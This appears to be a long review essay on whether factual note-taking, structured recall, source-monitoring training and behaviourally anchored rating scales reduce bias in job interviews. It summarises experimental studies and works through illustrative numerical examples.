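The argument for writing facts first assumes that interviewers use those facts to reach their judgement, but they may have reached it already. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguish memory-based judgements from on-line ones. If a friend unexpectedly asks whether someone you met last week would make a good salesperson, you have to make a memory-based judgement by searching your memory and judging from what you find. If you know from the start that you will have to judge the person, as an interviewer does, you can make an on-line judgement by forming an opinion as the information arrives and updating it as you go.

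Hastie and Park found that in memory-based tasks, people who remember more favourable evidence also judge more favourably. In on-line tasks, the correlation between memory and judgement is usually close to zero, and people keep their opinion after forgetting much of the evidence for it. *Impression Formation* reports three further experiments and likewise predicts a weak connection when people evaluate someone spontaneously while learning about them, and a stronger one when they don't. An interviewer who formed his opinion on-line can therefore record accurate facts on the form, give the score he already had in mind and then pick the facts that best explain it.

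Interviewers may form such opinions early. In *Workplace-based assessment*, experienced and inexperienced raters judged videos of medical trainees with patients, and researchers analysed their comments. While forming first impressions of a trainee with a skin patient, all the raters made inferences about matters such as the trainee's knowledge, personality or intentions. With a heart patient, 78% of experienced raters and 94% of inexperienced raters did so. Later in each case, the figures fell to between 33% and 61%. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing medical trainees, accepts that observers form impressions from the first moment, but advises them to concentrate on observable behaviour and to watch long enough to see some.

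Recording behaviour could still reduce bias if Hastie and Park are right. If what people remember is unrelated to what they think, a bad impression doesn't reliably make them remember more bad behaviour, so the notes could be fairer than the score. A separate judge who had only those notes might then reach a better decision than the interviewer. The finding also depends on how researchers measure memory. Most asked people to recall the original information. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, instead used material that people generated themselves, which he thought was closer to what they had in mind when judging. In a direct comparison, his measure showed a relationship between memory and judgement, while ordinary recall showed none.

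### A slanted record made of true sentences

A respondent quoted in *Assessment of Perceptions of Professionalism Among Faculty, Trainees, Staff, and Students* reported that whenever a minority resident (trainee doctor) came late to rounds, someone documented it in writing, even if the resident had been accompanying a patient to a test, but that nobody ever documented White residents' lateness. This is one person's account, but it describes a problem that a rule about wording cannot solve, because "arrived late" is a factual, verifiable entry and the unfairness lies in recording it only for minority residents.

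Suppose two job candidates each show 6 strong and 4 weak moments. The interviewer likes the first candidate and records 80% of her strong moments and 50% of her weak ones. For the second candidate he reverses the two rates. On average, the records will contain the following:

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong moments recorded | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| Weak moments recorded | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
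| Total recorded | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Strong share of the record | 4.8 / 6.8 ≈ 71% | 3.0 / 6.2 ≈ 48% |

The true share is 60% for both. A judge who reads the two records will prefer the first candidate, even if she doesn't know either person's sex or race and has no prejudice of her own. She can't tell from their length that anything is wrong, because the records are nearly equally long.

The general relationship is

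strong ÷ weak in the record = (strong ÷ weak in the interview) × (recording rate for strong ÷ recording rate for weak).

For the first candidate this is 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4, and for the second it is 1.5 × 0.625, or about 0.94. The distortion depends on the ratio of the two recording rates, so longer notes don't necessarily reduce it. If the interviewer halved the first candidate's rates, recording 40% of strong moments and 25% of weak ones, the strong share of the notes would still be 71%. A complete transcript removes the distortion because both rates are then 100%. An interviewer who recorded 80% of strong and 50% of weak moments for both candidates would flatter them equally, which is inaccurate but doesn't favour either. This supports taking near-verbatim notes, or at least making an entry under every planned question, because an interviewer who writes down only what seems notable can find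 different things notable in different people.

### Different readings of the same behaviour

Even when a record is complete, readers may interpret the same behaviour differently depending on who did it. *In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists* (2020) tested this by giving managers a performance review that was identical except for the employee's gender. The review was deliberately ambiguous about the employee's competence. Managers who believed that women in their profession no longer experienced bias rated the man's competence 0.48 points higher than the woman's. Among managers who rejected this belief, the ratings did not differ significantly. Giving managers the same information was therefore not enough to produce equal ratings.

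People don't always react this way. In *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race*, participants rated applicants who responded to a challenge with either anger or sadness. They rated the angry applicants as more competent on average (4.24 against 4.00), but neither the applicant's gender nor their race significantly affected competence ratings among 630 participants. The researchers had predicted a gender effect.

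Equal ratings can be misleading. According to psychologist Monica Biernat's *shifting standards model*, people judge members of a group against what they expect of that group. Researchers who use the model explain on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants called men and women equally "tall" but gave the men greater heights in feet. "Tall" meant tall for a woman or tall for a man, while a foot is the same length for everyone. In 1997, Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz similarly reported that people could judge a woman to be a better chief of staff than a man and still expect the man to score higher on tests of job skills.

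An interviewer who believes that men are better leaders might hear the same answer from a man and a woman. On a form that rates leadership from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), he might give both a 4, because each seems good compared with what he expected. On a second form, with a space for how many people each candidate could manage, he might write 12 for the man and 9 for the woman. An employer who moved from the first form to the second would therefore see d rise, although the interviewer's prejudice had not changed.

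Anchored scales probably fall somewhere between the two, because some anchors, such as "asked the colleague for his reasons", mean the same thing for men and women, while others, such as "handled the conflict well", leave room for a different standard. A common unit also doesn't remove the stereotype that led the interviewer to guess 9. A recorded fact could do more, because the interviewer has less to guess if the woman says she has managed 12 people and her former employer confirms it.

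Shifting standards might also affect what people write. Fuegen (2009), in *When performance begins to slip*, distinguishes the evidence people need to suspect that someone has a quality from the evidence they need to be certain of it. If people don't expect incompetence from someone, a few mistakes stand out and make them suspect it, but it takes many to convince them. Fuegen therefore expected people to record more of a White employee's failings in private notes than in an official log, but to record a Black employee's failings equally in both.

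Her participants read a summary of an employee's performance and recorded information either in informal notes "for your eyes only" or in a formal performance log. The number of negative behaviours they recorded depended on the combination of race and type of record, and so did the rate at which they fired the employee:

| | Informal notes | Formal log |
|---|---|---|
| Black employee | .45 | .54 |
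| White employee | .51 | .32 |

An interview form resembles the official log more than the private notes, so these results suggest that making a record more official could increase a racial gap. However, the experiment had only about 145 participants, and the effect on firing only just reached statistical significance. The participants were also assessing an employee with performance problems, whereas interviewers see good behaviour as well as bad.

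### Where the two accounts predict different results

Supporters of fact-only forms expect that recording behaviour will constrain interviewers' judgements, while sceptics expect interviewers to judge first and then either let that judgement shape what they record or ignore the record. A direct test would have actors from different groups give the same scripted answers, and would vary only whether interviewers were told to record just facts or to write freely. If the supporters are right, the gap between the groups' ratings will be smaller with fact-only notes. If the sceptics are right, the gap will remain even though the notes no longer contain adjectives.

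Researchers could check for selective recording by comparing interviewers' notes with a video of each interview. For each group of candidates, they could divide the share of strong moments that interviewers recorded by the share of weak moments they recorded. Supporters would expect this ratio to be about the same for each group. Sceptics who believe that impressions shape the notes would expect it to be higher for the group the interviewer favours. Those who think interviewers ignore their notes could expect equal ratios but unequal scores.

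Researchers could also remove any sign of the candidate's group from the notes and give them to judges who had never met the candidates. Other judges would read full interview transcripts, anonymised in the same way. Since both groups gave the same answers, the judges with transcripts should rate them about equally. If the judges with notes rate one group lower, what the interviewers chose to record or how they worded it must have produced the gap. If the judges with notes rate the groups equally but the interviewers' own scores still differ, a strict form, which leaves the score to a separate judge, would help, but the common form would not.

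The timing of the judgement is harder to test. Interviewers could give a private rating after two minutes, and the actors could then give much better or worse answers. Supporters would expect interviewers who wrote only facts to base their final ratings more on the later answers and less on the early rating. But asking for an early rating might make interviewers stick to it, so some should give only a final one.

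Interviewers using each type of form should answer both a subjective question, such as how good a leader the candidate is, and one in common units, such as how many people the candidate could manage. If a new gap is due only to the scale, the gap in common units will be just as large among interviewers who write freely as among those who use the fact-only form. If writing facts reduces stereotyping, that gap will be smaller among those who use the fact-only form, even if neither group shows a gap on the subjective question.

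## Experiments on taking notes and recalling behaviour before rating

The experiments closest to that ideal test change either what people write during an interview or what they list from memory before rating. Most note-taking experiments measure whether ratings become more accurate or predict job performance better. The recall experiments measure bias more directly, but their participants mostly rate people who already have the job.

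### Choosing to take notes and having to take them

Burnett, Fan, Motowidlo and DeGroot (1998) reported three studies in *Interview Notes and Validity*. Raters who wrote down candidates' behaviour gave more valid ratings. But when the researchers decided who would take notes and of what kind, raters who took no notes did as well as those told to take behavioural notes, and better than those told to take general notes.

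An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose half of all raters are attentive, and their ratings have a validity of .40, while the other half are inattentive and have a validity of .20. Notes make no difference to either group. Left to themselves, 80% of the attentive raters take behavioural notes, but only 20% of the inattentive ones do. The average validities are then

note-takers: 0.8 × .40 + 0.2 × .20 = .36

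others: 0.2 × .40 + 0.8 × .20 = .24.

Notes appear to add .12, although they have no effect. If a coin flip determines who takes notes, both groups contain equal numbers of attentive and inattentive raters, and both average .30.

Notes might also help people who like taking them and distract people who don't, so a benefit for some interviewers wouldn't show up in the average. In either case, an employer that makes the form compulsory is assigning notes to everyone, so the experiment with assigned notes better predicts the result.

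The comparison of behavioural with general notes is about as close as this research gets to testing the fact-only rule. It suggests that employers who require notes should ask interviewers to record behaviour. However, the comparison measured validity, which can be high even when interviewers are biased.

Other favourable findings about notes also depend on who chose to take them. Fischer and Breaugh (2021), in *An Investigation of Interviewer Note Taking in the Field*, summarise a 2002 experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo in which students watched recorded interviews with employees. Students who took more notes looked more attentive, and their ratings agreed better with those of the employees' supervisors. Attention could explain both the notes and the better ratings. Fischer and Breaugh also cite a 1999 review by Huffcutt and Woehr, who found higher validity in studies where interviewers took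 notes than in those where they didn't. But organisations that require notes may well be more careful about their questions and training too.

### Better memory without better judgement

Interviewers forget a lot, and notes clearly help them remember. Houdek Middendorf and Hoff Macan (2002), in *Note-Taking in the Employment Interview*, had participants watch videotaped interviews, and varied how participants took notes and whether they could review them. Taking notes made participants' recall more accurate but not their judgements, as one would expect from Hastie and Park's work on on-line judgement.

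Rereading their notes improved the judgement of participants who took notes in a conventional style. Employers might therefore gain more from having interviewers reread their notes before rating than from having them write more. Houdek Middendorf and Hoff Macan concluded that taking notes may matter more for memory and legal reasons than for improving interviewers' decisions.

Biesanz, Neuberg and colleagues (1999) tested bias more directly in *When interviewers desire accurate impressions*. They gave interviewers false information about applicants before simulated interviews, and encouraged only some of the interviewers to take extensive notes. All the interviewers wanted to be accurate. Among those who took notes, negative expectations had less influence on their overall impression of the applicant. But taking notes did not reduce bias in ratings of the specific characteristics covered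 by the false information.

Given that pattern, notes may help less on structured forms, which ask for separate ratings of specific competencies. Suppose a colleague warns the interviewer that the support-team candidate is difficult to work with. Going by this experiment, taking notes might keep the warning from lowering his overall impression of her, but he would still give her a lower rating on resolving disagreements. If the company then averages the competency ratings by formula, it leaves out the overall impression, which is where the notes helped.

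Writing also takes attention away from listening. Biesanz, Neuberg and colleagues proposed in *When accuracy-motivated perceivers fail* that interviewers who want to be accurate need enough spare attention to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies, in which an interviewer's expectation changes how the applicant performs. These prophecies re-emerged when attention was limited. But note-taking doesn't necessarily have this effect. In the 1999 experiment, the note-takers avoided self-fulfilling prophecies as well as the others did. Near-verbatim notes, which some official guides recommend, might take more attention.

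### Notes in real job interviews

Fischer and Breaugh studied notes from real job interviews at an American financial services firm. Ten employees had interviewed applicants for administrative assistant jobs by telephone, and the firm had hired 247 of these applicants. In calls of 20 to 30 minutes, the interviewers asked about five competencies, took notes on the rating form and rated each competency on a three-point anchored scale. An investment adviser then read the forms, interviewed the applicants he or she liked and chose one. Six months later, the adviser rated the new assistant's performance.

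Two doctoral students counted the notes, which averaged about 14 per applicant, and scored their detail from 1 to 5. About three quarters of the variation in the number of notes came from differences between interviewers. If interviewers who write more also give higher ratings, notes and ratings will correlate even if the number of notes an interviewer takes on an applicant is unrelated to that applicant's rating. Fischer and Breaugh therefore compared each interviewer's forms with that interviewer's own average.

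On this comparison, one standard deviation more notes went with a rating 0.12 standard deviations higher, and one standard deviation more detail went with a rating 0.18 higher. A rating one standard deviation higher went with job performance 0.15 higher. Multiplying the steps gives the indirect link between notes and performance:

number of notes: 0.12 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02

detail: 0.18 × 0.15 ≈ 0.03.

These effects are tiny, although the firm's single-question measure of performance and the absence of rejected applicants may have made them look smaller than they are. The results also depend on the correction. Without it, the link between the number of notes and ratings more than doubled to 0.29, and the link for detail shrank to 0.05.

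The larger problem is that cause and effect may be reversed. Fischer and Breaugh acknowledge that an interviewer who already likes an applicant may write more. Interviewers at this firm had a reason to do so, because they knew that the adviser would read their notes. Fischer and Breaugh argue that the notes did not merely inflate the ratings, since the ratings predicted performance. But an interviewer who recognised a good applicant by listening, and then wrote a long note out of enthusiasm, would also give a valid rating. The notes on their own hardly predicted performance, with correlations of .05 for number and .06 for detail.

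The researchers left an eleventh interviewer out of the analysis. This interviewer gave a score of 2 in 155 of 165 ratings and took fewer and less detailed notes than the others. The 33 assistants hired after these interviews performed as well as those the other interviewers had seen. The advisers' own interviews may have made up for the first one.

Fischer and Breaugh write that job-related notes should reduce interviewer bias, but they could not test this because the firm, citing privacy, would not share information about applicants' or interviewers' backgrounds. The coders also counted notes without separating favourable from unfavourable or relevant from irrelevant, so "lovely on the phone" would have counted the same as a description of how the applicant met a deadline.

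### Listing good and bad behaviour before rating

*Structured free recall* is closer to the common fact-only form. Before rating, people list the good and bad behaviours they remember. For the support-team candidate, an interviewer might list the 40 open tickets and the drop in complaints as good, and the forgotten reasons and the two early answers as bad.

How raters are asked to recall behaviour seems to matter. When they wrote down whatever they remembered, without separating good from bad, information they had received about earlier performance still affected their ratings. It also affected which behaviours they recalled, so an open list could reflect what they already believed.

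In *Reducing the effects of gender stereotypes on performance evaluations*, 247 college students read descriptions of male or female professors and rated their performance. Raters with traditional stereotypes rated women less accurately and more negatively, but these effects disappeared when raters used structured free recall. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so they could control the professors' performance and measure whether raters treated men and women differently.

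Baltes, Bauer and Frensch (2007), in *Does a structured free recall intervention reduce the effect of stereotypes*, tested structured free recall on racial stereotypes. Raters who endorsed a negative stereotype of Black men as managers rated Black men lower, and the procedure reduced this effect. Rudolph, Baltes and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Structured Free Recall Intervention*, tested it on stereotypes about body weight, with some ratings made immediately and others after a delay.

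Baltes and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why the procedure works. The results fitted the idea that it changes how strong a memory has to be before the rater retrieves it. In an invented example, an interviewer has six memories of a candidate, with strengths out of 10:

| | Strength of each memory | What he retrieves with a threshold of 7 for good and 3 for bad | What he retrieves with a threshold of 5 for both |
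|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 8, 6, 4 | One memory | Two memories |
| Bad behaviour | 7, 5, 3 | Three memories | Two memories |

The interviewer with unequal thresholds can be unfair without inventing anything, because he accepts a faint memory of rudeness as evidence but requires a vivid memory of tact. If listing both kinds of behaviour brings his thresholds closer together, he will judge the candidate more fairly from the same memories.

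This also suggests that a form could reduce the slant in written records by having separate spaces for evidence for and against the candidate. But requiring exactly three entries in each would make a candidate with nine strong moments and three weak ones look the same as a candidate with three of each. Interviewers should have to consider both spaces but be allowed to leave either one empty.

### Who benefits from structured recall

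*The effectiveness of three strategies to reduce the influence of bias* (Anderson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2015) compared structured free recall in evaluations of female leaders with error management and source monitoring, which asks raters to check where their memories come from. Structured free recall and source monitoring worked better than error management. But the strategies were less effective the more *implicit bias* raters had, meaning automatic associations that people may not openly endorse.

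The earlier experiments had found a benefit among people who held a stereotype. The results may be compatible, because someone can agree with a stereotype on a questionnaire without having strong automatic associations, or have those associations without agreeing with it. Perhaps raters with strong associations produce a slanted list even when they have to include both kinds of behaviour. If so, the procedure would help least with the interviewers who most need it, and an employer could not identify them by asking about their views.

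### Remembering something and feeling sure that it happened

Source-monitoring experiments are relevant to fact-only forms because they test whether people report facts correctly, before anyone turns those facts into a score. The method relies on the difference between remembering an event and merely knowing that it happened. An interviewer may be able to picture the candidate answering before he had finished his question, or he may feel certain that she interrupted without being able to recall the moment. That certainty is risky because interrupting will feel familiar to someone who already expects her to be abrupt.

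In 1975, the organisational researcher Barry Staw gave groups false feedback on how well they had done in a business exercise. Members who thought their group had done well described its interaction more favourably. They had apparently inferred the group's behaviour from its result, an error known as *performance-cue bias*.

Evans (2002), in *Using a source monitoring technique to reduce the effects of performance expectations*, showed 223 psychology students a 14-minute video of five men building a bridge from ropes and planks. Before the video, half the students heard that experts had ranked the group above 90% of others, and the other half heard that experts had ranked it below 90% of others. After the video, some students spent four and a half minutes learning to distinguish remembering from knowing. The rest spent the same time writing about why people work.

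All the students then went through a list of 40 behaviours, 20 of which were in the video, and marked those they had seen. The trained students were told to mark a behaviour only if they specifically remembered it. The table gives the percentage of behaviours they marked.

| Behaviour on the list | Untrained, expected a good group | Untrained, expected a poor group | Trained, expected a good group | Trained, expected a poor group |
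|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, in the video | 68% | 45% | 54% | 44% |
| Effective, not in the video | 23% | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| Ineffective, in the video | 57% | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| Ineffective, not in the video | 22% | 41% | 19% | 23% |

The untrained students' answers suggest that a factual form may not keep out prejudice. The students only had to say whether each behaviour on a list had happened, yet those who expected a poor group reported 41% of the ineffective behaviours that were not in the video, compared with 22% for those who expected a good group. An interviewer who fills in a form from memory could likewise use neutral language to describe things that never happened.

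Training nearly closed these gaps, which fell from 15 percentage points to 1 for ineffective behaviour that occurred and from 19 points to 4 for ineffective behaviour that didn't. Evans also reports effect sizes as the share of variation in students' answers that the false expectation explained. For effective behaviour that occurred, this share fell from 25% to about 6%, so a little of the bias remained.

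The trained students also missed more of the behaviour that had occurred. Averaged over the four combinations of expectation and behaviour, training cut correct reports from about 60% to 48% and false reports from about 24% to 15%. Among students who expected a poor group, roughly a third of the faults they reported had never occurred, with or without training. Training led students with different expectations to report similar things, but it did little to make their reports of individual faults more reliable. False reports would probably be rarer on an open form, which doesn't prompt anyone with invented events.

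Evans used statistical analysis to trace the bias to how readily the students said yes rather than how much they remembered. This readiness resembles the threshold that Baltes and colleagues proposed for structured free recall. Asking people to be sure doesn't solve the problem, because a familiar event can feel as certain as a remembered one. Evans cites a 1981 experiment by Rush and Beauvais in which the bias persisted even when raters were encouraged to rate only items they felt confident about.

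Evans and Richard Martell, who advised the thesis, published a similar experiment with 224 participants in *Source-monitoring training* (Martell and Evans, 2005). They found that the instructions reduced, and often eliminated, the effect of expectations. The design and number of participants are so close to those in the thesis that the two probably report essentially the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two confirmations.

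In *Effectiveness of source-monitoring training in reducing halo error and negativity bias*, 126 participants watched video segments of an instructor that were presented as taking place over a school year. Those who learned the distinction between remembering and knowing gave more accurate ratings, with less halo error and less bias towards negative information. This result extends the benefit from reports of behaviour to ratings.

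A note an interviewer makes at the moment of the interruption should be even better than a careful memory of it, because the note doesn't depend on a later feeling of familiarity. But interviewers often complete their forms after the candidate leaves. A form could ask them to separate what they wrote during the interview from what they added later, and to add only moments they can picture.

### Teaching people to observe and to score

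Source-monitoring training focuses on memory, while training in behavioural observation focuses on noticing and recording what someone does. *Frame-of-reference training* teaches raters to score against a shared standard. A trainer might play a recording of the support-team candidate's answer, ask everyone to score it, then tell them that experts gave it a 2 and explain why. Raters then practise on more recordings until their scores are close to the experts'.

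Interviewers can observe the same things and score them differently, and they can agree on a score because they share a mistaken belief about what happened. Cesare (1989), in *Accuracy of Performance Measurement*, therefore examined the accuracy of both observations and ratings in an experiment that varied the training method, including frame-of-reference training, and the amount of practice with feedback.

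Frame-of-reference training addresses bias in scoring, which fact-only notes do not, because it can teach interviewers to give the same score to equivalent answers from men and women. The trainer would need to include recordings of such answers from different people. If the experts who set the target scores are biased, the training will spread their bias.

Short courses may also fail to remove most of the differences between raters. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010) cites two studies of job-performance ratings in which effects specific to the individual rater accounted for much of the variation, 72% in one and an average of 58% in the other. These effects seem to have persisted despite various attempts to reduce them. Some of this variation is legitimate, since a boss and a colleague see different parts of someone's work. Members of an interview panel all hear the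 same answers and so have less reason to disagree, but the figures show how much a rating can depend on who gives it.

### Competencies in assessment centres

Assessment centres already separate recording behaviour from evaluating it, but they have not produced dependable scores for qualities such as communication. This suggests that separating the two steps is not enough.

King's College London's *Decisions should be made for people based on a firm foundation* (2025) describes a test by Duncan Jackson and colleagues, using scores from 2,917 people in British police assessment centres. The researchers calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between candidates instead of measurement error. It averaged .38 for competency scores and .91 for scores on whole exercises, compared with a common minimum of .70. Combining the two kinds of score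 brought no real benefit.

Measured in standard deviations, the typical error in a score is √(1 − reliability):

competency score: √(1 − .38) ≈ 0.79

exercise score: √(1 − .91) = 0.30.

A police officer could therefore lose a promotion over a difference in "communication" that is mostly error.

One explanation is halo within each exercise. Another is that people behave differently in different situations. A sergeant may calm an angry member of the public and then talk over everyone in a meeting, so there is no single level of communication for the two exercises to measure. A careful factual record would help a reader tell these explanations apart, but it would not remove real differences in behaviour between exercises.

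King's College London recommends scoring candidates on specific tasks, such as managing conflict in a simulated meeting. The equivalent in an interview would be to score each answer and rely less on competencies that draw on several answers. But interview questions are more alike than a role play and a group exercise are, so the gain in reliability could be smaller.

Higher reliability would not make the scores fairer, because an assessor who consistently marks down a regional accent is still reliable. If errors are random, the observed group difference is the underlying one multiplied by the square root of reliability. An underlying d of 0.50 would appear as about 0.31 in scores with a reliability of .38, and as about 0.48 with a reliability of .91. An employer that switched from competency scores to exercise scores might therefore see the gap between groups widen by about half and blame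 the new method, even though assessors were treating everyone as before.

### From rating professors to hiring

It is unclear how much of this research applies to job interviews. In most of the recall experiments, students used written descriptions or videos to rate people already doing a job. A student who reads about a professor has nothing to lose by giving a high rating, whereas an interviewer may have to work with the candidate for years and can usually hire only one.

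When working interviewers and managers watched a recorded interview, taking notes helped them answer questions about what the applicant had said but made no significant difference to how suitable they found the applicant. This resembles the result for students, so the weak link between memory and judgement is less likely to be peculiar to them. Professionals might still respond differently from students to structured free recall, since they may have firmer habits to overcome.

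The benefit to an employer would also depend on how many of its interviewers hold the stereotype. Suppose 30% of them take half a point off women's ratings, and a recall exercise stops them completely. This removes an average penalty of 0.15 points. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the standardised gap (d) between the ratings of equally good men and women falls from about 0.19 to zero. If only 5% of interviewers impose the penalty, d starts at about 0.03, and few employers interview enough people to notice the change, although a woman rated by one of those interviewers still avoids the same half-point penalty.

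A video or written description also removes the interviewer's influence on the candidate. In the simulated interviews in *When interviewers desire to confirm negative expectations*, some interviewers aimed to be accurate and others aimed to confirm their expectations. Those aiming for accuracy gathered information more thoroughly from applicants they had reason to doubt. Interviewers who wanted to confirm their expectations asked such applicants relatively few questions, and the applicants performed relatively poorly as a result. Even a complete and truthful record of these interviews would contain weaker answers, so a fair judge would give lower scores. To prevent that, an employer has to control the questions as well as the notes.

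## Experiments on the design of rating scales

Interviewers who ask fair questions and keep a complete record may still score the answers by their own standards. Anchored scales are meant to make them apply the employer's standards instead.

To isolate the effect of anchors on bias, researchers would have raters score equivalent answers from candidates of different groups, with half the raters using a scale with anchors and half using the same scale without them. The questions, the number of points on the scale and when raters score the answers would stay the same. Few researchers have done this. Most comparisons of rating scales change something else along with the anchors, or measure how well raters agree and how well ratings predict job performance instead of measuring bias.

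### Anchors and applicants with disabilities

According to Levashina and colleagues, Reilly, Bocketti, Maser and Wennet (2006) compared a five-point interview scale with an anchor at every point, the same scale with anchors only at the top and bottom, and a scale with no anchors. An applicant's disability influenced ratings least when all five points had anchors. Levashina and colleagues think the anchors drew raters' attention to behaviour that mattered for the job.

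Five anchors may also work better than two because most candidates score between the extremes, where a scale with anchors only at 1 and 5 leaves interviewers to their own judgement. If so, the middle anchors do most to limit bias, but the Army supervisors supplied almost no material for them.

"Disability bias" in these experiments can mean more generous ratings as well as harsher ones. Levashina and colleagues pooled three studies of structured interviews, with 431 people, and found that applicants with disabilities scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than other applicants. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 lower to 0.47 higher, so the true difference could be zero. Raters also favoured disabled candidates in *The Structured Interview* (Brecher, Bragger and Kutcher, 2006), and structuring the interview reduced the effect. A scale that removes this favouritism will lower disabled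 applicants' scores, which may surprise an employer who adopted it to help them.

The favouritism towards disabled applicants may be a product of the laboratory setting. Levashina and colleagues note that all the research on disability in structured interviews took place in laboratories, typically with undergraduates watching videotapes of actors playing disabled applicants. A student loses nothing by rating an actor generously, but a manager who worries about sick leave or the price of new equipment might rate a disabled applicant too harshly. Nobody has shown that anchors would reduce that bias equally well.

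### A colleague's opinion and the previous candidate

In *Reducing assimilation and contrast effects on selection interview ratings*, Lubbe and Nitsche (2019) tested whether behaviourally anchored rating scales (BARS) reduce two other distortions. In an *assimilation effect*, a rating moves closer to an earlier assessment, as when an interviewer marks a candidate down after hearing that a colleague gave her a 3. In a *contrast effect*, the rating moves away from the earlier assessment, as when an adequate candidate looks weak because the one before her was outstanding. They ran two experiments using systematically varied videotapes of selection interviews.

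Behaviourally anchored rating scales reduced assimilation effects by 40%. If the colleague's 3 would have lowered the candidate's score by a full point on an ordinary scale, it would lower it by about 0.6 of a point on an anchored one. Contrast effects also shrank, but by too little to rule out chance.

An employer can more easily prevent the influence of the colleague's 3 by having interviewers submit their ratings before they talk. The result is more useful as a hint about influences that an employer can't keep out of the interview, such as stereotypes. A stereotype also gives an interviewer an expectation before the candidate has spoken, and it may affect the rating in much the same way. This is an analogy, because Lubbe and Nitsche manipulated earlier assessments, not the candidate's group. Even if the analogy holds, more than half of the effect would remain.

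Contrast also matters for group bias. In Biernat's shifting standards model, an interviewer who expects less of women may give a merely competent woman a high score. Anchors should prevent this by replacing the expectation with a fixed description, but contrast is the effect on which Lubbe and Nitsche have the weaker evidence.

One recommendation is to use behaviourally anchored rating scales (BARS) mainly where raters get no training or assess people only occasionally. Many hiring managers fit that description. Thorough training reduces contrast effects, but it takes a lot of time.

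### Agreement and prediction

Levashina and colleagues report that Maurer (2002) found that behaviourally anchored rating scales improved both the accuracy of ratings and the agreement between raters. Job experts who used the scales rated no better than people without that expertise. Apparently the anchors described the experts' standard well enough for non-experts to apply it, which would help a company whose interviewers come from several departments. These results are weaker evidence about fairness, because interviewers who share a prejudice also agree.

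Taylor and Small (2002) pooled 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour. Interviews with anchored scales had an average validity of .35, against .26 for those without. If an employer hired everyone it interviewed, about 61 in 100 people rated in the top half would perform in the top half with anchored scales, against 58 without. Agreement between raters was .77 with anchors and .73 without.

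Levashina and colleagues suggest that the higher validity might come from better agreement, from a closer connection to the job, or from both. The figures allow a rough check. Other things being equal, validity rises with the square root of reliability, so better agreement alone would lift it to

.26 × √(.77 / .73) ≈ .27.

That accounts for about a tenth of the difference. Something else must explain the rest, and anchors are only one candidate. Nobody randomly assigned employers or researchers to write anchors. Those who wrote them probably also analysed the job more carefully and wrote better questions, and either could have raised validity on its own. Even a randomised comparison with this result would show only that anchors improve prediction, and ratings can predict better without becoming less biased.

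Wiesner (1992), in *The Contributions of Job Relevance, Timing, and Rating Scale*, used random assignment. He videotaped job interviews with recently hired social welfare caseworkers in Canada and later obtained their supervisors' ratings of their work. He then chose three caseworkers, whose performance was below, near and above the group's average, and showed their tapes to 90 social work students. Sixty of the students heard the same job-related questions and answers. Some scored each answer as they heard it, while others took brief notes and scored the answers at the end. Half of the students using each method had a guide with sample answers for the points on the scale, and the other half had only the numbers 1 to 5.

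| When students rated | Scale | Validity | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each answer | Sample answers | .85 | .88 |
| After each answer | Numbers only | .66 | .86 |
| At the end, with notes | Sample answers | .63 | .73 |
| At the end, with notes | Numbers only | .36 | .03 |

Students who took notes and then rated on a bare scale hardly agreed, but agreement rose to .73 with sample answers. Among students who rated each answer immediately, sample answers made almost no difference to agreement. Sample answers may therefore matter most to interviewers who wait until the candidate has left before rating, as the American and Canadian government guides advise. Notes did not give these students a common standard, although Wiesner asked only for concise notes and did not compare factual notes with any other kind.

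With only 15 students in each row, the figures are imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the .36, for example, runs from about −.19 to .74. Across both timings, the improvement in agreement was statistically significant, but the improvement in validity was not. The validities are also higher than an employer should expect, because Wiesner deliberately picked three caseworkers who differed in performance, which made them easier to rank. All three were women, so the experiment can't show whether the guide would have changed how students rated women compared with men.

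### The case against formats

In their 1997 review of interview structure, Campion and his co-authors attributed the popularity of anchored scales more to logical appeal than to strong research. Frank Landy and James Farr had been more critical in *Performance Rating* (1980), a review of three decades of research on how supervisors rate employees. They concluded that the format of a scale made little difference to the quality of ratings, and they called for a moratorium on comparing formats. The 1974 hospital study, in which Smith and Kendall's laborious scale barely improved agreement between supervisors, is typical of the evidence available to them.

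Murphy, Martin and Garcia concluded in *Do Behavioral Observation Scales Measure Observation?* (1982) that these scales largely do not measure observation, even though raters only have to report how often someone does something. A rater who can't recall how often a lecturer invited questions can still infer a plausible frequency from a general impression that the lecturer was good. Raters are more tempted to do this as they forget the details. Evans's students made much the same error with a simple checklist, reporting different behaviours depending on what they had heard about the group.

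Defenders of BARS replied that researchers had not tested the method as designed. Bernardin and Smith argued in 1981 that the printed scale was originally one part of a longer procedure, which Smith had invented with Kendall. Raters were meant to record and scale incidents as they observed them, and to give a summary rating only at the end. Many later studies left out the record and gave raters the scale only after the observation was over. On this view, the disappointing results apply to anchors used without notes. The argument is fair and favours combining the two, as the common fact-only form does, but it isn't evidence that the combination works better.

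Researchers also often judged a format by how much halo its ratings showed, assuming that less was better. This measure is doubtful because some people are good at most parts of their job, and a format that artificially spreads out their scores will look like an improvement while making the ratings worse.

Interviewers also have an easier task than supervisors, which is another reason to discount the sceptics. A supervisor has to match a year of mixed conduct to a handful of examples, whereas an interviewer scores the answer to a known question, and whoever writes the anchors can predict roughly what candidates will say. Levashina and colleagues read the later interview studies as consistently favourable to anchored scales. That seems right for agreement between raters, but "consistently" is too strong for bias, where their case depends chiefly on the experiment by Reilly and colleagues.

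### Anchors that match the wrong moment

Anchors can also introduce bias. Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, had 180 people watch and rate videotaped lectures. The anchors on the scales were examples of good or bad performance that occurred on the tapes but were not typical of the lecturer. Ratings moved towards these examples.

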